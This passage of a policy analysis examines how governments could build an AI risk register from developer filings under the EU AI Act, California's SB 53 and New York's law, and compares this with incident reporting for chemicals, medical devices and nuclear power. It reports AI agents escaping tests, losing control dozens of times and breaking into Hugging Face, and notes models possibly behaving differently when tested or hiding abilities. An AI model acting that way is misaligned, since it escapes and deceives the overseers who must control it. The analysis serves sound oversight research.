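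He adds that, under the narrow reading, the act would oddly cover an ordinary specialised system in internal use but exempt the most capable general-purpose models, which pose the greatest risks.

The broader reading seems stronger for a model that a company's staff use every day, but it relies heavily on a recital, which cannot override an article. The phrase "in the Union" may also exclude a model whose users all work in San Francisco. Pistillo considers another route, through Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers when people in the EU use a system's output. That route may not help if the output never leaves the company.

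Testing is the hardest case, because a company that has only tested a model has not yet put it into service. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that an internal-only research model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's duty to report may therefore depend on whether its staff were already using that model for ordinary work when the test began.

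The dispute matters less if a company later releases the model, because the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess a model's risks throughout development. If the company never releases the model and the narrow reading is correct, the AI Office might receive only the company's general safety framework. It would not receive a Model Report with test results.

#### California's approach to internal use

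SB 53 avoids this argument because it explicitly covers internal use. Developers must submit quarterly summaries even if they never release the model, so the law is clearer than the EU's on internal use.

Officials reading the summaries must still rely on the company's description. Kwon and Casper note that the statute requires no underlying test data and gives the state no independent way to check the summaries. A company must also review its safeguards before using a model "extensively" internally, but the law does not define "extensively", which could mean daily use by ten researchers or by half the workforce.

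Quarterly reports can also become outdated quickly. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then trains further and connects to new tools every day in February. By March the model may have very different abilities, but the company might not have to report them before the next quarterly report if its own rules treat each change as minor. If Anthropic had reported at the end of each calendar quarter, its first summary covering Mythos Preview would have come five weeks after internal use began and a week before the public announcement.

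### Risks that no single developer can see

A criminal can divide a task among several companies' models. One model might summarise a target's public records, another might explain an old software flaw, and an open-weight model might write the attack. The first two companies would see ordinary requests, and the open-weight model's developer would see nothing. All three could accurately report that their models had caused no incident.

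The legal definitions make such a pattern harder to report. SB 53 requires a developer to report incidents involving "its frontier models", but only encourages it to report incidents involving smaller models. The $1 billion damage threshold also applies to each incident separately, so a thousand attacks that each cost $2 million would cause $2 billion in damage without any of them qualifying.

Agents from different companies can also cause harm together, and a developer's risk assessment is unlikely to cover every agent that its own might encounter. Suppose one company's purchasing agent sends instructions to another company's payment agent, which treats them as authorised and empties an account. Each developer may have tested its own agent thoroughly and found no fault. Each might conclude that the other's model was responsible, and an official would need records from both to reconstruct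 the events.

A register built on filings would leave out events that the developer does not notice, including some harm that only its victims can see. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion before OpenAI did, and outside researchers found the agents' posts on the German wiki. The Next Web observed, in discussing the wiki, that this is an obvious weakness of a reporting system.

California and New York partly address this by letting members of the public report critical safety incidents. The state agencies can choose whether to review those reports, whereas California must review reports from developers. A victim may also not know that an AI model was involved. Hugging Face recognised its intruder as an AI agent, but a small hospital might record a similar intrusion as an ordinary cyberattack, and it would not reach the register.

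### Who holds the reports, and who may share them

Even complete filings would go to different governments under different secrecy rules. Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces California's rules, and the law firm Davis Polk summarises New York's.

| Report | Holder | Permitted recipients | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California incident report | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, Governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Anonymised, combined information each year from 2027 |
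| California internal-use summary | Office of Emergency Services | Personnel with a specific need to know | Nothing |
| California whistleblower report to the state | Attorney General | Same as for incident reports | Anonymised annual report |
| New York incident report or internal-use summary | Department of Financial Services | Other governmental entities, including the Attorney General | Depends on the department's annual report |
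| EU Model Report or serious incident report | AI Office | Other authorities, under confidentiality rules | Usually nothing |

California exempts its incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law, so journalists and researchers cannot obtain them by request. It does this for good reason, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its restrictions could help someone repeat the escape, and companies may write more frankly if competitors cannot read what they file.

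The rules on sharing between governments cause more trouble for a register. California's clause letting officials pass reports on mentions incident reports and whistleblower reports, but not internal-use summaries, which the state must restrict to people who specifically need to know. It is therefore unclear whether federal officials could receive those summaries, which contain the state's only regular information about unreleased models. New York's act explicitly lets its department share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other governmental entities. Illinois will hold another set of reports starting in 2027.

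Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. They may exchange such information with regulators outside the EU, but only under agreements that guarantee adequate confidentiality.

A federal reporting rule could bring American incident reports together, since both states' laws allow for an equivalent federal standard. After New York amended its act in March 2026, Davis Polk noted that no such standard existed. If one were adopted, only New York would be sure of receiving copies of the reports. A developer that broke the federal rule would also violate SB 53, but California might not have a report that revealed the violation.

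#### What a government without a reporting law could obtain

The UK has no reporting law of this kind. Its officials can read the frameworks and transparency reports that companies publish, along with the EU's list of models with systemic risk. They can also ask companies for more information, and can test open-weight models without permission, as AISI did with GLM-5.2.

The British government would find confidential filings much harder to get. California's list of permitted recipients includes the US federal government but no foreign one, so Britain might receive an incident report only if the US government chose to pass it on. New York refers more broadly to other governmental entities, but its legislators may not have had foreign governments in mind. The EU could share information under a suitable agreement, but Article 78 refers to regulatory authorities and AISI is not a regulator, so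 the British government might have to designate another body to receive it.

#### Can officials combine anonymised reports?

Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual reports on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The reports will not cover the internal-use summaries, and the office must remove anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Hugging Face break-in may not appear because the state judged it below the reporting threshold.

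Combining such a report with one from another government would be difficult. Suppose California listed three incidents and New York listed four in the same form. A developer may have reported the same event to both states, so the true total could be from four to seven. An official would need the developer's name, the date or a shared case number to find the duplicates, but neither state's law provides for a shared number. Removing names may not hide a company's identity when only a few are large enough to be likely candidates. Careful officials may therefore leave out dates and technical details too, which would make the duplicates almost impossible to find.

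## How far can a government rely on what developers file?

A filing can mislead officials even if it arrives on time and covers the right model. The developer may withhold facts or describe them in a flattering way. It may also report honestly but be wrong because its tests missed something. Officials may misread even an accurate filing if they compare its figures with those of another company that measured something different. Fines can discourage a company from withholding information, but they cannot make it report a capability it has not found.

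### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 several times since the law took effect. In February 2026 it complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety framework requires safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group told Fortune (2026) that the model had passed the high-risk threshold, but that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented those safeguards before release. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI had set out a narrower reading in the safety report it published with the model.

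SB 53 requires each company to follow rules it writes itself, so the company is also the first to interpret them. An official who had read OpenAI's framework in January could reasonably have expected safeguards that OpenAI did not think it had promised.

The Midas Project's September complaint is easier to check. In May, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document SB 53 requires. The company promised to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign it a tier from one to three in each category. Each tier would require particular safeguards. But according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

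OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, a separate internal policy, and had given Astra that policy's highest cyber rating, "critical". The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control. Two months after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test, an official filling in the register entry on break-ins would therefore have found a cyber rating for Astra but none for loss of control.

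OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them. Its framework uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and has a section on model reporting, so the ratings could be in a confidential Model Report filed with the EU. That would not fully answer the complaint, because SB 53 also requires a public summary of a large developer's catastrophic risk assessments. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its Preparedness Framework ratings are the assessments the law requires, and that the newer framework only explains how those ratings fit the regulations. The company made roughly that argument to Fortune.

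Neither complaint appears to have led to an official finding. The caption of California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. In response to subpoenas, the company allegedly sent public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

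OpenAI can contest these allegations in court, and the count of 80 may mix trivial lapses with serious ones. But even if only a tenth were serious, they would outnumber the OpenAI incidents publicly known by mid-September. The state and OpenAI also differ on how the company discovered the Hugging Face attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In its August account, OpenAI said an alert on its own systems led its staff to the agents. The difference could matter in a future case, because SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident.

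### What Anthropic published and what METR read

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every few months under its own safety policy. The August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. One chapter is about whether AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, which would give officials less time to prepare for each new model. According to the public version, AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

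METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report came to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

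Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has doubled the speed of progress, so even the difference between 1.97 and 2 can matter. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

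This is a mild case of shading. Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate, and a court would be unlikely to call it materially false. But the company left out its doubts about the estimate, and officials would have needed to know about them to fill in the register's confidence field.

METR published a fuller study on the same day, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of the study. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The staff saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive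 access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for information.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but that a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

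Publishing the details could speed up the race that officials worry about, but that is a much weaker reason to withhold the evidence from a government bound to keep it confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should ask for the full report and subpoena Anthropic. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so officials would at least know what to ask for.

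METR's other reviews of Anthropic's filings were mixed. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) found that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. An official who had copied the February conclusion into a register would have recorded the right score with too high a confidence rating.

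Some outside reviews involve less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Reviewers who work only from a report can find weak arguments or contradictions in it, but they cannot discover an incident that the company left out.

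### What developers do not know

The August Risk Report also disclosed a fault that Anthropic had found in its own safeguards. A classifier, an automatic filter that screens for dangerous requests, had a gap that the company did not notice for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, explains that the discovery led Anthropic to revise an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons. The gap must have begun before the February report, so anyone who relied on that report was relying on a flawed safeguard. A penalty for false statements would not have helped, because Anthropic did not know the statement was wrong.

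Capabilities are even harder to know about than safeguards. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer that reported a 27-hour time horizon at the start of a quarter might have a 48-hour model by the end.

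Measuring such a model takes much more work than measuring its predecessors. The tester has to write tasks that would take a professional several days and find out how long skilled people need to do them. METR has also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation, so comparing a model with them no longer shows the limits of its abilities. Many important research tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run next, have no answer that a computer can check.

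Older tests remain cheap to run but stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. Testers call this saturation. Two models can both score 98% even if one is far more capable. Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated by August, according to the security blogger, and the company kept its risk rating at "low" but with noticeably less confidence. An official who saw only the rating would not have known that the company had become less sure of it.

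Even on a test that is hard enough, the result depends on how much effort the tester puts into getting the model to succeed. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain network on each independent attempt. A developer that runs ten attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who runs a hundred has more than a 99% chance of getting in at least once. The developer could truthfully report that its model never succeeded, but the report would be a poor guide to what an attacker could do.

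Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its assessment. It also lists the possibilities that Anthropic's models are better at covert behaviour than the company believes and that abilities change suddenly as models grow. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing and governance, argues more broadly that observing a model's behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governments now demand.

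That argument is strongest for claims that a model cannot or will not do something. A successful break-in during a test is good evidence of capability, whoever ran the test, but a failed one is weak evidence of safety, especially if the tester stopped early. Officials could therefore accept most bad news in a filing at face value and ask for much more detail behind the good news.

### Measures that do not match

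When the California legislature passed SB 53, it found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026, a dataset of legal rules) and called for standardised reporting. But the law lets each developer choose its own tests and thresholds. After examining an OpenAI policy blueprint, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that comparable transparency reports depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control.

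METR's study of Anthropic shows how much an estimate can depend on the method, even when the data are good. The study's main benchmark was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other plausible analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' capabilities, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

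The estimate also depends on the choice of models and baseline. Mowshowitz notes that an earlier Anthropic system card gave an acceleration of about 1.7, and that the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR included newer internal models. A slow period before October 2025 would also make the later increase look larger. If Anthropic reported 1.9 and a competitor reported 1.4, an official would need to know the baseline, models and method behind each number to tell which company was accelerating faster.

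In a 2025 study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure how well a company describes its approach to risk, so they could help officials identify missing content, but a company with an excellent framework can still run poor tests. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to frameworks. Under SB 53, developers decide which changes are material enough to publish, so an official who wants to compare this year's framework with last year's should keep a copy of each version.

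### What a developer gains or loses by being honest

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 26 minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. If the developer saw a one-in-ten chance that anyone would discover an omission, its expected fine would be at most $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. A frank disclosure that cost the company 2% of one day's revenue, about $1.1 million, would cost more than California's maximum fine.

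SB 53's fines alone give a large company little reason to disclose something embarrassing. Yet *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead", while accepting that they could understate risks if nobody outside can check. It argues that published frameworks create a written record, which regulators can use if a company's claims turn out to be false or incomplete. The Midas Project did something similar when it compared OpenAI's framework with the company's system cards. Outsiders cannot do this with the quarterly summaries on internal use, because those are confidential.

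SB 53 bans false and misleading statements. The legal risk may encourage vagueness as well as honesty, because a company that writes only that its safeguards are "robust" is harder to prove wrong than one that gives a detection rate.

Reputation can also encourage disclosure. Mowshowitz, who was at first sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that the company did not have to reveal, though he made this judgement conditional on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst of it. A company that wants to be known for candour has a reason to publish its mistakes, but this pressure doesn't apply to one that sells mainly on price or doesn't care what safety researchers think of it.

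#### Securities law

Companies that sell shares to the public face a stronger threat from investor lawsuits. In the United States, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material misstatement or omission in the registration documents, usually without proving that the company intended to deceive them. OpenAI has confidentially filed for an offering that could value it at nearly $1 trillion, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. A 1% fall in that value would be nearly $10 billion. Only some shareholders could claim for their losses, but the potential liability is still far larger than an SB 53 fine.

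Anthropic's disclosures suggest that investors may get plainer language than the public does. In early November, Anthropic stated in its share offering documents that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. On 10 November, it amended them to state that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The public wording in August had been "not yet by a factor of 2". Securities law may not explain the whole difference, because Anthropic's models had improved since August and METR had published its assessment in the same week as the first statement to investors.

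Securities filings have two drawbacks as a source for a risk register. They cover risks to investors, which only partly overlap with risks to everyone else. Companies' lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk to prevent later complaints about omissions, so officials can learn little from these lists about which hazards are likely.

#### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal what a company has left out of its filings, and SB 53 protects some who do. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who tells the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the claim but does not have to prove it. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each person who uses it monthly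 updates on the company's investigation.

The definition of a covered employee includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors do not qualify, although AI companies use them for testing and security work. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments to the bill that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

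An engineer who repaired the software service that OpenAI's agents took down in early July, before the Hugging Face break-in, might have realised that the agents were out of control. But that engineer might be left out, because repairing software services is not obviously the same job as managing critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law. It would help less if the engineer had seen something dangerous but legal.

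Whistleblowing also works better when a company is hiding a risk than when it doesn't know about one. If nobody at a company has tested whether a model can evade monitoring, employees have no result to leak. They could still report that the company skipped the test, which would let officials lower the confidence rating.

### What silence proves

If a state office receives no incident reports in a quarter, it has some evidence that no incident occurred, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often companies report. Suppose, for illustration, that a reportable event has a 30% chance of happening in a quarter and that companies report half of such events. Suppose also that there is at most one event per quarter and that there are no false reports.

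Out of 100 such quarters, 30 would contain an event. Companies would report the event in 15 of those quarters, so the office would hear nothing in the other 85. An event would still have happened in 15 of those 85, or about 18%. In general, if *p* is the chance of an event in a quarter and *r* is the share of events that companies report, the chance that an event happened in a quarter with no report is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*).

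| Share of events that companies report | Chance of an event before the quarter | Chance after hearing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 30% | 28% |
| 50% | 30% | 18% |
| 90% | 30% | 4% |

If the UK's 1-to-5 likelihood scale applied to a single quarter, a 30% likelihood would score 5, 18% would score 4, and 4% would score 3. A quarter with no reports could therefore leave the score at 5 or lower it to 3, depending only on the reporting rate, which no official currently knows.

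The first row applies to events outside the legal definition. If the law doesn't require a company to report near misses and the company never does so voluntarily, a lack of reports is no reason for an official to lower the estimated likelihood of a break-in. According to California, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times, and the state had treated the best-known case as below the threshold.

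A long period without incident reports can also be evidence that companies are under-reporting. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that companies report 10% or 90% of events, and expects a 30% chance of an event each quarter. The chance of four quarters without a report would be 89% if companies report 10% of events, but only 28% if they report 90%. After a year without reports, the official should therefore consider the lower reporting rate about three times as likely as the higher one. Those odds would change if events were rarer than the official had assumed, and incident reports alone cannot show whether events are rare or under-reported. To tell the difference, the official would need to find some events independently and check how many of them companies had reported.

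## How have company reports served as government hazard records in other industries?

Chemicals, medical devices and nuclear power have all had that kind of check. In each industry, the government's record of hazards depends heavily on reports that companies must file, and someone has found gaps in those reports by comparing them with other evidence or examining them closely.

### Chemicals: the EU's registration dossiers

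The EU's main chemicals law, REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), requires a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and supply data on its hazards. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment sums up the principle as "no data, no market" (BfR, 2018). Companies must supply more data for larger tonnages.

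The company's dossier becomes the government's record almost directly. The dossier is a database file divided into standard topics, called endpoints, such as whether the substance harms reproduction or how quickly it breaks down in the environment. National authorities rely on the dossiers to decide whether to request more studies or regulate a chemical, according to the German Environment Agency's *Chemicals Regulation REACH*. A company can sometimes skip the standard test for an endpoint by arguing that the test is unnecessary or by using data on a similar chemical, a method called read-across that spares laboratory animals.

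The two German agencies spent several years checking the quality of the dossiers. *REACH Compliance* (Springer, Herrmann and colleagues, 2015) evaluated 1,814 dossiers on substances registered at 1,000 tonnes a year or more. It found that 58% failed at least one requirement and reached no conclusion on another 42%. Only one dossier passed on every endpoint. Two common faults were tests on a material that did not match the registered substance and studies that did not follow the official guidelines.

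Many of the undecided cases involved substitute data or arguments for skipping a test, so the agencies examined those next. In the second part of the review, Oertel, Maul and colleagues (2017) reported that between 12% and 61% of the data was missing or needed amendment, depending on the endpoint.

The third part covered substances registered at 100 to 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in *REACH Compliance*, first screened 2,053 dossiers and found that 8% of the endpoint entries failed. They then examined a random 500 of those dossiers more closely and found that 24% of entries failed, 45% passed and 31% remained undecided. Entries on harm to wildlife failed most often, at 46%, so at least 46% of the sampled dossiers had at least one failed entry.

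The reviewers mostly checked formal requirements, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of the chemicals are dangerous. Their "non-compliant" category is also not a legal finding by ECHA. The undecided entries should worry anyone planning an AI register, because toxicologists with standard tests and written criteria still could not classify almost a third of the entries in the time they had. For reproductive toxicity, the share was 76%.

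By the end of 2013, ECHA had also checked more than 1,000 dossiers and judged 69% of them non-compliant, according to BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*. By 2019 industry had submitted more than 90,000 dossiers, and about a third of those ECHA had checked fell short, according to the European Commission (2019). Neither figure is a reliable estimate for all dossiers, because ECHA did not choose most of the early ones at random and gives priority to some kinds. The German random sample gives a better estimate.

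Until 2020 the law required ECHA to check only 5% of dossiers. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2020/507* raised the minimum to 20%, and its preamble cites the German work as evidence that a significant number of dossiers were probably non-compliant. ECHA had until the end of 2023 to meet the new minimum for substances registered at 100 tonnes or more, and has until the end of 2027 for the rest. If a check finds that information is missing, ECHA can order the company to supply it. In February 2024, ECHA announced that it had checked about 15,000 registrations since 2009, or 21% of the total, according to JD Supra.

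The extra checking seems to have helped. ECHA's 2026 review of the law found that the dossiers had improved, according to EU Transition Pathways, a European Commission website for industry. But the review also listed data quality and late updates among the remaining difficulties, according to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026).

### Medical devices: the reports outside the public database

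The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives far more reports than ECHA, and most describe events. According to *Polydioxanone implants*, a review of one surgical material, manufacturers and importers must report when they learn of information that reasonably suggests one of their medical devices malfunctioned or contributed to a death or serious injury.

The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. Each report has a written account and coded fields for the device, the type of event, the fault and the effect on the patient. The FDA removes confidential details and publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Hospitals, distributors and patients can also report, so the database can contain several records of the same event.

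An official can use MAUDE to learn what kinds of things go wrong with a device, but not how often, because nobody knows how many events go unreported. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* gives this as a reason not to use the database to estimate how common any event is. The database has about 53,000 device records for 1999 and about 2.9 million for 2025. This increase does not show that devices became 50 times more dangerous, because more of them are in use and reporting habits may have changed.

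From 1997 the FDA let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. Shuren, who ran the FDA's device centre, explains in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that this allowed staff to concentrate on new and poorly understood risks. He put the number of exemptions at 108. The aim was reasonable, but for most of the programme's life the summaries did not appear in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of device reports.

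Journalists brought the programme to wide attention. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists showed that breast implant makers had used summary reports for thousands of apparent injuries. In March 2019, Kaiser Health News reported that more than 1.1 million incidents had stayed out of public view since 2016, according to ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports*. The total from 1999 to April 2019 was over six million events, according to FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting Data Files*.

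The public record on surgical staplers had become misleading. MAUDE contained 84 reports of harm related to staplers, while the FDA had received nearly 10,000 reports through the summaries, according to KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database*. The FDA later reviewed stapler reports, counted more than 32,000 malfunctions, over 9,000 serious injuries and 366 deaths, and proposed moving staplers into a higher risk class, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA shutters its alternative device report database*.

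This failure differs from the one in chemicals because the manufacturers had sent the FDA what it asked for. The record was in two parts, and people outside the agency could see only one. California's quarterly summaries on internal use could create a similar problem. An official in another government who counted only the incident reports would miss part of the record, as the surgeon did.

The FDA began to correct this in 2017 by requiring manufacturers to file a public companion report giving the number of events in each summary. Manufacturers still reported more than 190,000 injuries in summary form in the first nine months of 2018, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In June 2019 the FDA ended the programme, revoked the exemptions of the last 13 manufacturers and published the old data. Manufacturers can still summarise some malfunctions, but those summaries are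 public and cannot include deaths or serious injuries.

Shuren also acknowledged that even individual reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late, duplicated or biased. The FDA has therefore been developing a system to find problems in data from routine medical care, using a unique code on each device to trace it from the factory to the patient. That would give officials evidence that does not depend on manufacturers deciding to file reports.

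### Nuclear power: event reports and resident inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own staff at power plants as resident inspectors and also requires plant operators to submit two kinds of report. Operators must file a licensee event report when, for example, a plant loses a system needed to shut down the reactor or remove its heat. A separate rule, known as Part 21, requires them to report a defective part that could cause such a loss.

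Suppose one of several backup water pumps fails. The others still work, so the plant has not lost the safety function and the operator does not have to file an event report. But if the pump failed because of a design defect, Part 21 is meant to alert the NRC to the defect, since other plants may have bought the same pump. NRC staff study the reports for safety problems and apply the lessons elsewhere.

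In mid-2009, inspectors at one nuclear plant noticed defects that the operator might have failed to report. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff then reviewed event reports from December 2009 to September 2010 and found 24 that seemed to involve a reportable defect but had not led to a report under Part 21. The NRC Office of the Inspector General gives these figures in its *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011).

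The auditors checked the control room logs of three reactors themselves and concluded that, for every failure of a safety-related part that operators reported, several others fell below the threshold for an event report. They also found that the operators of at least 28% of the country's reactors did not normally report a defect unless it also counted as a reportable event. The NRC could discover this because it had inspectors on site and could read the operators' logs. Ofcom, by contrast, learned of TikTok's and OnlyFans's wrong answers from the companies themselves.

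The operators may not have been hiding anything. The NRC had revised Part 21 in 1991 to reduce duplicate reports, and some of its guidance implied that an operator who had considered the event rules had no further duty. Some resident inspectors read the rule the same way. Their routine inspection programme did not require them to check defect reports, and the NRC had not fined any operator over defect reporting for at least eight years. Inspectors on site therefore also needed clear instructions on what to compare.

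In its audit, the NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended clearer rules and adding defect reports to routine inspections, but the NRC was slow to make the changes. In documents both titled *Status of Recommendations*, Uhle (2016) described some of the recommendations as still open, and Ordaz (2017) wrote that staff were still carrying them out. In February 2026, the NRC rule still allowed an evaluation under the event-reporting rules to satisfy the duty to report defects.

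### What made the reports useful

Despite their faults, these records let officials run searches and comparisons that would be impossible with a pile of company statements. Because the EU dossiers follow a fixed format, German reviewers could screen 2,053 of them with database queries and then draw a random sample. An FDA analyst can pull up every report with the same fault code, whichever company filed it. A thousand reports of surgical staplers failing to fire suggest a fault in the product, even though any one of those failures might have been the surgeon's error.

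The measures also have to keep the same meaning over time. A death is as easy to recognise in 2025 as it was in 1999, and a guideline fertility study follows written instructions, so another laboratory can repeat it. By contrast, when the number of Part 21 reports fell sharply after 2001, the NRC could not tell whether plants had fewer defects, because operators disagreed about what they had to report.

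Officials could not have judged the record's quality from the filings alone in any of these industries. The German agencies had to apply their own criteria, and the NRC needed logs and interviews. A regulator also needs enough specialists to do this work and the legal power to demand corrections.

### How well the comparison fits frontier AI

The United States had 94 nuclear reactors at 55 plants in January 2026, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026). There are fewer frontier AI companies than nuclear plants. In 2024, the US Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to meet its proposed AI reporting threshold.

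| | Chemicals | Medical devices | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Over 90,000 dossiers | Over 2 million reports a year | 94 reactors | About 15 developers or fewer |
| What officials count | Results of standard studies | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | Lost safety functions and defective parts | No agreed unit |
| Pace of change | A substance stays the same | New products with identifying codes | Reactors run for decades | New models every few months |
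| Evidence from outside the company | ECHA's own checks, but of company data | Reports from hospitals and patients | Resident inspectors | Mostly voluntary reviews |

The most serious problem for the comparison is that there is no agreed unit for counting AI incidents. If a thousand agents in one training run all try to reach the internet, a developer could report one incident or a thousand. California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times is hard to interpret for the same reason. Even in the nuclear industry, which has decades of practice, people disagree about what counts. When the NRC's auditors identified 11 event reports that seemed to contain unreported defects, the agency's own staff agreed about only five.

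AI models change quickly, which weakens the lesson from chemicals in particular. A sound fertility study from 2010 still describes the same substance today, so ECHA's checks were useful even though it took until 2023 to check a fifth of the larger dossiers. A regulator of frontier models could not work at that pace. Developers may also be tempted to rely on an old model's test results for a new version, much as chemical companies use "read-across" from data on a similar substance. The German reviewers could judge whether a company had properly justified its read-across, and they rejected 17% of these cases. No comparable rules exist for deciding when two AI models are similar enough to share test results.

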